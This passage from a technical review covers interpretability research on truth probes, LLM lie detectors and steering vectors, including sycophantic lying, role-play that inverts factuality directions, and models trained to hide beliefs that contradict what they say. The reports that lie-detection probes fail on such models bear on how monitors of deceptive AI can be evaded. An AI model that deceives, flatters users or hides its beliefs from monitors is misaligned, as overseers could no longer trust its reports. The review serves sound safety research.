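They added two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model a science or mathematics question and noted its answer, say A. They then repeated the question with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. If the user favoured D and the model switched to D, they counted this as a lie. In the matching honest example, the user favoured A and the model answered A. The model agrees with the user in both examples, so a probe can't tell the lie from the honest answer by detecting agreement.

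In the expectation-inverted dataset, the model is prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements then count as lies because they go against what the user expects.

Logistic-regression probes in layer 33 had an AUROC above 0.95 on the domain they were trained on. Probes for any of the five kinds of truth also worked on the other four and on some earlier tests of deception, but they did little better than chance on the two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them.

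Probes may transfer between the kinds of truth less well than the results suggest. A language model produced the false definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements by changing true ones, sometimes by adding "not" or "no". Negation therefore correlates with falsehood in four of the five sets, and a probe could rely on that correlation. Transfer to the ethical examples is harder to explain this way, because they come from a different dataset.

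The success of joint training, which Ying and colleagues take as proof that a general direction exists, proves only that one vector can classify every domain. The domains may still have nothing in common. Suppose truth shifts activations by 4 along the first coordinate in domain A and by 4 along the second in domain B, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in both coordinates. The table gives the AUROC of three probes.

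| Probe | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A: (1, 0) | 0.998 | 0.5 |
| Trained on B: (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Trained on both: (1, 1) | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The joint probe is the sum of two unrelated directions, and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for many more. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, and only slightly worse than each separate probe on its own task.

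Testing on a domain left out of training is a better way to tell a shared direction from a sum of separate directions. Such tests give good evidence for a direction shared by the five kinds of truth, but little evidence for one that also covers sycophantic lies.

### The Mahalanobis cosine

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues replaced the ordinary cosine between two probes, w_A and w_B, with the Mahalanobis cosine,

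cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Take the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose ordinary cosine is 0. If the covariance is diag(9, 1), the numerator is 9 − 1 = 8 and both square roots are √10, so the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.8.

In general, this measure is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test examples. Here the scores are h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. The first coordinate has three times the standard deviation of the second, so it dominates both scores, and the probes rank most examples similarly. (The causal inner product uses the inverse of a covariance matrix instead, because it compares differences between word vectors.)

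The correction matters because the activations in these experiments had 8,192 numbers but fewer than 200 effective dimensions. Two probes can differ completely in the thousands of directions along which the activations hardly vary, without any effect on their scores. For example, the definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements, although its ordinary cosine with the empirical probe was near zero. Over all pairs of domains, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

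Ying and colleagues leave the theory behind this close fit to future work, but much of it follows from the definition. If w_B is the best linear classifier for the test domain, it is proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), and the numerator becomes

w_AᵀΣw_B ∝ w_A·(μ₊ − μ₋)

This is the distance between the test domain's two classes along probe A. Divided by the spread of A's scores, it measures how well A separates the classes, as the AUROC also does.

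The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore more useful for explaining transfer after the fact than for predicting it. Computing it requires w_B, which must be trained on labelled examples from the test domain, and anyone who has those examples can measure the AUROC directly. Its practical use is to show that two probes with an ordinary cosine near zero may still classify examples similarly.

### Base models and chat models

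Developers train a base language model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Post-training seems to make the model represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. In the base versions of two Llama models, with 70 and 8 billion parameters, probes trained on the factual kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The probes for factual truth and for sycophancy also pointed in more similar directions in the base models.

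Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The comparison doesn't establish this, because post-training changes both behaviour and activations, and either could change without the other. The result also depends on the probe's settings, since in two Qwen models the shift appeared only when the researchers penalised large weights much more strongly.

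### Erasing truth

If truth directions differ in generality, it should be possible to remove some and leave others. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a probe, removes its direction from every activation by the same subtraction that Bolukbasi and colleagues used for gender, then trains a new probe on what is left, and so on. Ying and colleagues used INLP in two stages:

1. Train on all domains together and remove five general directions, one after another. Then do the same for directions that only some of the domains share.
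2. Train on each domain separately, using what is left, and extract four more directions per domain.

The first general direction was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% accurate on a test about insider trading, with the other domains in between. Most directions from the second stage were accurate on their own domain and close to chance elsewhere. Such a direction may represent a special kind of truth, but it could also reflect a quirk in how one dataset's false statements were worded.

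The number of directions INLP finds is not good evidence that truth has many dimensions. In the two-number example at the start of the report, the concept shifts activations only along (1, 0), but the best classifier points along (1, −0.8). Removing the classifier's direction leaves activations that vary along (0.8, 1), and a cut-off along that line still classifies 68% of examples correctly. So INLP would return two perpendicular directions for a concept that has only one.

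Removing (1, 0) instead leaves only the second coordinate, which has the same average in both classes, so no linear classifier can beat guessing. Belrose and colleagues generalised this idea in 2023 with least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which makes the class averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance.

Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one kind of truth at a time and then trained new probes. Accuracy on the erased kind fell to chance, while probes for the other kinds still worked on their own domains. But some of these probes no longer transferred to other domains where they had worked before. Which transfers failed depended on which kind had been erased. This is consistent with some directions being shared by several domains but not all, and the evidence doesn't depend on counting the directions INLP finds.

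### Reading without steering

To test whether the directions affect output, Ying and colleagues moved to Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions. They paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

before and after shifting the activations in layer 15 by a fixed amount along a direction. The 14 domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds of the right answer by 1.05. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered it even more.

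Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions may be enough for monitoring a model, but that controlling it requires domain-specific ones. The effects are small, though, and without results for random directions, it is hard to tell how much effect any shift of this size would have. The test also favours directions from factual datasets, because all its questions are factual.

The choice of estimator is another possible reason for the general direction's failure. INLP returns classifier weights, which are often poor steering vectors. Marks and Tegmark compared estimators on a task where Llama-2-13B labels statements as TRUE or FALSE. They scored each intervention from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the model treats false statements like true ones). With training data on cities, including negations, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.33 and the difference of means scored 0.85, although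 the two classified statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were closer, at 0.61 and 0.81. A general direction computed as a difference of means might therefore steer better than the one Ying and colleagues tested.

### Truth, plausibility or the expected answer

Plausible text is often true, so a truth probe might only be detecting how likely the text is. Marks and Tegmark tested this with negated statements, for which the more probable text tends to be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which would make the statement false. Across the city statements, the correlation between truth and probability was 0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for negated ones.

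They also trained probes on text without factual content that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth conflict. A probe that works on both affirmative and negated statements must therefore detect something besides plausibility, but the same conclusion doesn't follow for an early-layer probe that reverses on negations.

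Steering distinguishes truth from text probability less well. Marks and Tegmark steered Llama-2-13B to treat false statements as true. The truth direction scored 0.85, and the difference of means between likely and unlikely text was not far below, at 0.70. The test statements were Spanish translations, for which truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95. Steering along a direction can thus have the expected effect even if the direction represents something else.

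Truth is also hard to separate from common belief. Marks and Tegmark, as well as Bao and colleagues, acknowledge that their probes might respond to what people generally accept, since nearly all the training statements are uncontroversial. Separating the two would require statements that most people get wrong but the model gets right.

A network may learn to represent something close to truth because this helps it predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false, so knowing whether the text so far is true helps to predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false along a straight direction. A direction that arises this way would help predict the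 rest of a text, which may depend on who is supposed to be writing it.

The evidence on whether context affects truth probes is mixed. When Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B five example questions, three of them with wrong answers, their probes classified the next answer about as well as after five correct examples. So wrong answers in the context don't necessarily make a probe misclassify another wrong answer as correct.

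Instructions to play a role have a larger effect. The probes of Ying and colleagues had an AUROC of about 0.55 on the expectation-inverted dataset, where true statements count as lies. This fits neither of two simple explanations, since the AUROC should be near 0 if the probes tracked literal truth and near 1 if they tracked agreement with what the user expects. A probe trained on that dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

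von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. That comparison matters because a probe can otherwise succeed by recognising the role-play prompt. (A direction for factuality can even reverse in the course of one conversation.)

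Lie detection also requires distinguishing what is false from what the model itself represents as false. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and checked the beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Activation probes detected prompted lies better in more capable models, across 31 models, but did much worse on the 13 trained models. A language model that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but this comparison favours it because Cooney selected models whose beliefs were visible in that reasoning.

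## Factuality during a conversation

A truth probe can classify the same answer differently at different points in one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept the model and the probe fixed and varied only the text before a question. They found that answers on the "factual" side of a direction at the start of a conversation could be on the other side a few turns later.

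A truth probe's output should sometimes depend on context. For example, whether "The children are wet" is true of a picture depends on what the text has already said about the picture. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that truth probes in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters responded to relevant premises, but also to unrelated ones, which should have made no difference. Lampinen and colleagues used questions whose answers no conversation should change, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

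### Questions and margins

The main experiments used the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. A language model wrote yes/no questions and then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was true, which made "yes" the factual answer to half of them. Generic questions covered basic science and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Other questions were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

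The procedure had four steps:

1. Write each question twice, once with "Yes" as the model's answer and once with "No".
2. Record the activation at the answer token.
3. Train a logistic-regression probe, with a penalty on large weights, to separate factual from non-factual answers on 90% of the generic questions. Keep the other 10% for testing.
4. Put a conversation before the questions and apply the same probe after each turn.

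Supplying both answers makes it possible to score an answer that the model would not have given. If φ is the probe's score before its conversion to a probability, a⁺ the factual answer to question q and a⁻ the other one, the margin is

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

summed over the questions. Suppose the factual answer to one question scores +3 and the other −2. The margin is 5. If the scores after a conversation are −1 and +2, the margin is −3, so the probe now ranks the wrong answer higher.

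The margin doesn't change when both answers' scores shift by the same amount. If a conversation lowered the scores from 3 and −2 to −1 and −6, the margin would still be 5, but a monitor with a fixed cut-off at zero would reject both answers. A negative total doesn't mean that every question has flipped, since three questions with margins of 1, 1 and −5 add up to −3.

Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer where the probe did best on held-out generic questions, including questions asked after the conversations under study. This favours layers where the generic questions stay correctly classified, but not an inversion on the topic questions.

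### Opposite day

The first test used a short prompt in which the user says that today is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, and in one of them the reply is that the Earth is larger than the sun. The announcement alone greatly reduced the margin on held-out science questions, and adding the examples made it negative. A direction for ethics, computed from questions about right and wrong, reversed in the same way.

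The model's own answers changed too, and its accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99% to 12%. The probe might therefore have learned which answer the model is supposed to give, which in an empty prompt is nearly always the factual one.

To remove this ambiguity, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, still labelled by the facts. Suppose activations had two coordinates, one for truth and one for being the expected reply. In an empty prompt, the factual answer is at (1, 2) and the other answer is at (−1, −2). On opposite day, they are at (1, −2) and (−1, 2). A probe along (1, 2) scores the factual answer 10 higher than the other in the empty prompt but 6 lower on opposite day, while a probe along (1, 0) scores it 2 higher in both. Training on both prompts favours the second probe, much as adding negated statements stops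 a truth probe from relying on polarity.

### Replayed conversations

All the later experiments on factuality used the refitted probe. Lampinen and colleagues took one published conversation about whether a chatbot is conscious, and another in which the chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and finally describes itself as a god. Gemma had produced neither conversation, but the researchers inserted both as if it had, and changed the chatbot's name to match.

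The margins for generic questions stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations, while those for the topic questions became negative. The probe trained without opposite day gave similar results. In the consciousness conversation, the scores of all answers also drifted towards "non-factual", which the margin doesn't measure.

The table shows how often the model itself answered correctly.

| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
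|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 12% | 95% | 95% |
| Model identity | 90% | 27% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 45% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | – | 0% |

The chakras result is easier to interpret than results on questions about a chatbot's experiences, where the right answers are open to dispute. It also shows that "generic" is a matter of degree. Accuracy on identity questions fell by 27 points, perhaps because the chatbot in the script had claimed to be a god.

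The script might have been confusing simply because it was written for another model. Lampinen and colleagues therefore reused the user's messages from the consciousness conversation but had Gemma generate its own replies. The margin on the topic questions again became negative.

### Arguments, corrections and stories

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin rose and fell with each message, depending on which side the model was arguing. A single exchange could undo part of a long drift. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a message saying the model was under evaluation, and a reply in which the model criticised its earlier claims. The margin on chakras questions recovered substantially but stayed below zero. Unexpectedly, the margin on generic questions fell, although the model still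 answered 95% of them correctly.

Fiction had much less effect. When the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model's turn contained one about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin on related questions barely changed. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma shifted it somewhat more, but far less than the conversations did. Mentioning false claims is therefore not enough to produce the larger shift. But the fictional label is not the only difference between the stories and the conversations, since the model's turns in the conversations repeatedly assert the claims as its own.

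### Other models, layers and steering

In Gemma 3 27B, the inversions appeared at the first layers where a probe could reliably read factuality, around layers 24 to 26, and persisted in later layers. They were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and mostly absent from the 4-billion-parameter version, possibly because it processes long contexts less well. Qwen3 14B also showed an inversion on opposite day. It couldn't be tested on the conversations because its accuracy on the consciousness questions was only 52% to begin with.

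Contrast-consistent search, which finds a truth direction without labels, was even less reliable. Of 100 runs, 70 found a direction that classified at least 90% of generic questions correctly in an empty prompt. After a conversation, many of these directions did worse than chance even on generic questions.

Lampinen and colleagues needed a different direction for steering, because changing activations at the answer token comes too late to change the answer. They trained a probe on the token before it to predict whether the right answer was "Yes" or "No". Adding this direction made the model say "Yes" more often in an empty prompt and after the consciousness conversation, but "No" more often after the chakras conversation. So a direction that steers the model as expected in one long conversation may not do so in another. The experiment also does not show whether the factuality direction at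 the answer token affects anything the model does.

Steering can depend on context even when the contexts are neutral. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) computed the direction that most increases the probability of words related to a concept in each of eight neutral contexts. A direction taken from one context kept only 10% to 40% of its alignment in another. In early layers, directions for the same concept from different contexts were nearly perpendicular.

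### Truth, role or fitting answer

The inversions may mean that the model changes what it represents as true. Alternatively, the model may be playing a character, and the direction tracks what that character takes to be true. A third possibility is that the probe only ever measured which answer fits the text so far, rather than truth.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play reading over a lasting change in what the model represents as true, for three reasons. The margin reversed from one message to the next in the argument between two copies, there was a partial recovery after one critical exchange, and replaying a script worked about as well as a real conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) adds some support. It describes a direction associated with a chatbot's default persona and reports that certain natural conversations move the model away from that persona.

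*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) gives similar evidence from models playing historical figures such as Darwin. It scores false statements that the character would have believed by how true the model represents them to be, where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. Training Llama-3.3-70B on a character's answers raised these scores by only 0.05. Prompts and examples in the context also changed what the model said but had little effect on its truth representation.

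For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues trained the same model on harmful medical advice, which makes models misbehave far beyond medicine. The scores of the most affected falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities, rose by 0.28. When challenged, this model maintained its false claims 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the models trained on a character's answers. The truth direction also rotated, and probes trained before and after the medical training had a cosine similarity of about 0.58.

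These results don't directly contradict the inversions, because the prompts and examples established who the character was, but the character had not spent several turns defending the claims. The main analysis also put the statements in the user's turn, although scoring them in the model's turn made little difference.

Most of the results so far would look the same if the probe measured which answer fits the conversation rather than which is true. In the replayed conversations, the margin became negative for the topics on which the model's own answers became mostly wrong. The ordinary answer still fits in a story, and a change of speaker changes which answer fits. Other truth probes are known to have this weakness. In one test by von Klinski and colleagues, the prompt required square brackets, and the model's turn gave either a right answer in round brackets or a wrong one in square brackets.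 On Llama-3.3-70B, all but one of the published probes had an AUROC below 0.4, so they mostly ranked the wrong answer in square brackets as more truthful. The exception had its sign reversed in most of the other tests.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found another possible confounder. Tran trained a probe to recognise correct answers in the first turn of a conversation, froze it, and had the user ask Qwen2.5-7B to answer again. The probe's score rose for 79 of the 80 questions that the model got wrong both times. It also rose when a wrong answer became right, so Tran concluded that the probe tracks the answer the model keeps rather than truth. Tran found some evidence of this pattern in Llama-3-8B, but it did not replicate on new questions in four other models.

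The main evidence against the fitting-answer interpretation is the refitted probe, which had to pick the factual answer even when the prompt demanded the opposite. But the opposite-day prompt can't show whether the probe tracks the truth or the speaker's view, because someone playing opposite day still knows the real answers. The table shows which descriptions apply to the factual answer about chakras.

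| Context | True | Matches the speaker's view | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | yes | yes | yes |
| Opposite day | yes | yes | no |
| After the chakras conversation | yes | no | no |
| Chakras conversation, then opposite day | yes | no | yes |

The training data covered only the first two contexts, where a probe for the speaker's view does exactly as well as a probe for truth. The negative margin after the chakras conversation shows that the probe doesn't follow truth alone. The margin doesn't show whether the other influence is the speaker's view or the expected reply, because the factual answer matches neither.

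Adding opposite day to the end of the chakras conversation would test whether the probe follows the expected reply or the speaker's view. The margin should become positive in the first case and stay negative in the second. Lampinen and colleagues don't report this combination.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a direction in the same Gemma model that does seem to follow the current character. They trained a probe on the model's choices between pairs of tasks. On average, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 lower than harmless ones under the default persona and 1.15 higher under an "evil" persona. A probe trained on the output of a separate text-embedding model did not show this reversal, so the wording of the prompts probably doesn't fully explain it. Steering along the direction also changed the choices of every persona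 tested. The direction is stable if it is labelled "what this character prefers" but not if it is labelled "harmless", and "factuality" may be a similar mislabelling.

### Whether the original information survives

When a margin is inverted, the facts may still be readable along another direction, so the inversion doesn't show that the model has lost them. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* how a context can add a new arrangement without erasing the old one. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4 × 4 grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B only long sequences in which each word was followed by one of its neighbours. After about 1,400 words, the words' average activations formed a recognisable grid along their first two principal components.

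To measure the change without relying on pictures, they summed the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words,

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

A small E means that neighbours on the grid are also close together in activation space. E would be zero if all activations were identical, but then the grid would not be visible. E reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting permitted next words.

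When the days of the week were in a scrambled order, the model learned to follow the new order. The usual arrangement still remained in the first two principal components, and the new one appeared in the next two. If truth behaves similarly, a conversation could add a direction for the character's view and leave one for the facts intact.

The probe that von Klinski and colleagues proposed gives some evidence for this in Gemma 3 27B. They trained it on simple facts, negations, and questions with an instruction such as "always answer with No", and labelled the examples by factual truth. They then tested it on true and false answers placed after a prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." The probe still separated true answers from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.67 for a similar probe trained without the contradictory instructions.

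A similar remedy failed in the long conversations with the same model, which is puzzling. The length of the conversations could be responsible, but there are other differences. The more successful probe reads the token that ends the model's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues read the "Yes" or "No" itself. Applying both probes after every turn of the chakras conversation would show which difference matters. If a probe fixed in advance still picked out the facts after the other probe's margin had reversed, the model could not simply have replaced one set of facts with another.

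*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) proposes a more general remedy, which splits a concept's direction in each context into a part that all contexts share and a remainder perpendicular to that part. Different stages of a conversation could serve as the contexts. The training examples would still need to separate truth from the speaker's view, because otherwise the shared part could represent either one.

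## Steering vectors for behaviours and traits

Steering can fail on short, separate questions as well as after long conversations. For example, a vector that makes a chatbot more agreeable on average may make many individual answers less agreeable. Even if a vector works reliably, quite different vectors may work about as well, so it is hard to single one out as the network's own direction for the behaviour.

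### Contrastive steering

The most common method is contrastive activation addition, which Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2023. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied it in six steps:

1. Write multiple-choice questions about a behaviour, each with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. Label the answers "(A)" and "(B)" in random order.
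2. Append the letter of the matching answer to the question and record the activation at that letter in one layer. Then do the same with the other letter.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first and average over all n questions:

v = (1/n) Σ [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)]

4. On a new question, add λv to the activation at the last token.
5. Measure the model's preference for the matching answer,

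m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

where a logit is the score a model gives to a token before it turns the scores into probabilities.

6. Repeat with seven values of λ between −1.5 and 1.5, and fit a straight line to m. The slope of the line is the steerability.

The vector v is a difference of means. The random order in step 1 matters because otherwise v might mostly represent the difference between the tokens "A" and "B". Since m is the logarithm of the odds of the matching answer against the other, a slope of 1 means that each unit of λ multiplies those odds by 2.7. A negative slope means that steering has the opposite of its intended effect.

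### The same vector on different questions

Tan and colleagues computed vectors for 40 datasets in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Most of the datasets came from a large collection of questions that a language model had written about chatbots' personalities and attitudes. In every dataset the slope varied widely between questions, and in several datasets it was negative for almost half the questions. Some datasets had two clusters of questions, and steering moved the models' answers the wrong way in one of them.

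Part of this variation comes from the answer format. In one dataset about self-awareness, steering worked better when the matching answer was "A", while in another, about accepting correction, it worked better with "B". Many vectors also steered better towards "Yes" than "No". In some datasets these biases accounted for much of the variation between questions, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

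The bias must come from how the model responds to the vector, because a general tendency to answer "A" would shift m equally at every strength and leave the slope unchanged. Suppose that adding v raises the log odds of the matching answer by 1 and also raises the log odds of "A" over "B" by 1.5. The total effect is +2.5 when the matching answer is "A" and −0.5 when it is "B". The average is still 1, but adding v lowers the log odds of the matching answer on half of the questions. Shuffling the letters in the training questions cancels the letters' own contribution to v, but adding v can still raise the log odds of one letter through its effect on later layers.

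Tan and colleagues also applied the vectors to prompts with an added instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer without the instruction were mostly easy to steer with it (the rank correlation was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen), though the vectors had less effect on average. Transfer tended to be worse when the instruction had changed the model's unsteered answers more. This is a drawback in practice, because people often want steering to produce answers that a model would not normally give.

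The datasets ranked similarly by steerability in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77, even though the models differ in size, architecture and training data. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

They also pointed out that a successful test on similar questions is only weak evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. Any smooth function is approximately linear in a small enough neighbourhood, so adding a vector may have a consistent effect there even if the concept has no single direction across all contexts. Transfer to other prompts is a stronger test.

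Failed steering is also hard to interpret. Tan and colleagues found many behaviours that hardly responded to steering, but the cause may be how they computed the vectors. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports hundreds of concepts that appeared unsteerable until researchers slightly changed the tokens or layers used to compute the vectors.

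### Seven prompts for the same behaviour

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) varied the prompts used to compute the vectors while keeping the model, layer and questions fixed. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 of the datasets, with 250 training and 500 test questions for each.

Their prompts had three optional parts: an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five example answers, and the answer itself at the end. The two prompts in a pair differed only if they included at least one of these parts, so there were seven usable combinations. The test questions always had the same plain format.

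All seven types of vector increased the preference for the matching answer on average, and none was clearly the best. But the cosines between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain the low values, because vectors from the same prompt type had cosines above 0.99 when Braun and colleagues redrew 200 to 500 training examples.

Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives one likely reason. At the end of an unanswered question, the model is about to choose an answer, while at the answer token it is about to predict whatever comes next. The activations at these two positions serve different computations, so activation differences measured at one need not point the same way as those measured at the other. The three most similar prompt types all included an answer plus an instruction, examples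 or both, and had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.61 to 0.86.

Steering reduced the preference for the matching answer on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. Mostly the same datasets were easy to steer with each prompt type, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types. The effects on individual questions were much less similar. The effects of the vector from prompts with five examples but no instruction or answer were even negatively correlated with those of many other vectors. Two vectors can therefore have nearly the same average effect while increasing the preference for the matching answer on different sets of questions.

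The format of the task can matter as much as the wording. *Causality ≠ Invariance* examines function vectors, which researchers build from the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. For the same concept, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. Vectors from other heads, chosen because they represented concepts consistently across formats, were more stable. But the function vectors steered very well when the format stayed the same, so the best heads for steering are not necessarily those that represent the concept most stably.

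### When the individual differences agree

A steering vector is the average of many activation differences, one per question. Braun and colleagues found that it works better when these differences point in similar directions. Across the 36 datasets, when the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and their mean was higher, steering tended to have larger effects and to produce the opposite of the intended effect on fewer questions.

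The lengths of the vectors give an idea of how much agreement there is. If all individual differences are equally long and have an average cosine of r with each other, then with many questions

length of one difference / length of the average ≈ 1/√r

because the parts that disagree cancel out. Braun's thesis reports ratios of about 2 for the most steerable datasets and more than 4 for the least steerable ones. These correspond to average cosines of about 0.25 and less than 0.06. Even in the best datasets, then, two questions typically give differences about 75 degrees apart.

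The same quantity determines how quickly the vector settles as the number of questions grows. The earlier formula for the cosine between two independent estimates, S / (S + N/n), gives the values below, with S = r and N = 1 − r for differences of length 1:

| Length ratio | Average cosine between differences | Cosine between two vectors, 10 questions each | Cosine between two vectors, 100 questions each |
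|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.87 |

Braun did observe faster convergence in the more steerable datasets. For most datasets, a vector from 150 questions had a cosine above 0.95 with one from 500, but the 150 questions were among the 500, which raises the cosine. Under the same assumptions, a cosine of 0.95 here implies only about 0.86 between vectors from two separate sets of 150. That is still far above many of the cosines between prompt types.

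But prompt pairs with similar activation differences don't necessarily produce a vector that steers well. Prompts with an instruction and no answer produced very similar differences, and in most datasets a vector from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector. These vectors still steered no better than the others. Every pair contrasted the same two instructions, so the differences may have been similar because they shared a shift caused by the instructions' wording.

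The other predictor was how well the two classes separate along the steering vector, measured as the distance between their means in standard deviations. Better separation correlated with better steering across the 36 datasets, but Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that this does not hold consistently in other settings.

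Separation along a trained classifier's direction is easier to misread. When Braun projected the training activations onto such directions, the two classes separated almost completely, even in a dataset that was hard to steer. But with 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, a flat surface can separate nearly any division into two classes, even a random one, so the classifier would have to be tested on new examples to tell whether it had found the behaviour.

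### A cylinder around each input

Gao and colleagues tried to explain why one vector helps some inputs and not others. They start from the ideal change for a single input, which is the difference between an activation r_c that would produce fluent text with the concept and the current activation r. They assume that this difference is a sum of contributions from many concept directions:

v_d = r_c − r = α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + αₙaₙ

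Some of these contributions have components perpendicular to v_d. These components must cancel, because the sum of the contributions has no component perpendicular to v_d. This cancellation follows from arithmetic and would hold for any set of directions. The account's additional claim is about what happens when a steering vector disturbs it.

A steering vector v comes from other inputs, so it usually deviates from v_d. Gao and colleagues split it into three parts:

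v = v_axis + v_plane + ε

The first part lies along v_d. The second lies in a plane perpendicular to v_d, defined by the perpendicular part of the target concept and the main perpendicular direction of all the other concepts. The remainder, ε, supposedly matters little. Positions can be described in cylindrical coordinates around v_d, using the distance along the axis, the distance from it, and the angle around it. Depending on the angle, the deviation from the axis mainly adds either the target concept, which makes steering easier, or competing concepts, which weaken or delay the effect.

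The favourable angles differ from input to input, and Gao and colleagues proved that they can't be reliably predicted from v_d and v alone. This is because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same v_d if there are more concepts than dimensions. For example, with concept directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), a v_d of (1, 1) could consist of one unit each of the first two concepts or about 1.4 units of the third.

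They tested the account on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat, using a language model to judge whether the output expressed the concept and remained coherent. Shrinking the part of the steering vector perpendicular to v_d made the concept appear only at higher strengths but kept the text coherent for longer. Removing that part entirely gave the most stable output. This isn't yet a practical method, because computing v_d requires a version of the same prompt that already asks for the concept.

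The researchers also compared pairs of inputs and found that those with similar vectors v_d did not respond more similarly to steering. The correlation between the cosine of two inputs' v_d and the gap between the strengths at which the concept first appeared was −0.034. The account predicts this result, but so would many other explanations, including that the strength of first appearance is a noisy measurement.

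Gao and colleagues found better evidence by searching for the favourable angles. For each input, they optimised vectors of 20 different lengths to make a target sentence more likely, took the main direction of these vectors as the axis, and measured the loss at many points around it. The regions of low and high loss stayed in much the same place at different points along the axis, as the account requires, and their positions differed between inputs. Finding a main direction and two secondary ones is not itself evidence for the account, because any collection of vectors has them.

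The proof rules out predicting the outcome for a single input from v_d and v alone, but other information may still help. In several of the datasets that Tan and colleagues studied, knowing which letter labelled the matching answer helped to predict how well steering would work.

### Many vectors with the same effect

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that even if a vector works on nearly every input, this can't be evidence that it represents the behaviour, though researchers often treat it as such. The paper's reason is that infinitely many other vectors would have the same effect.

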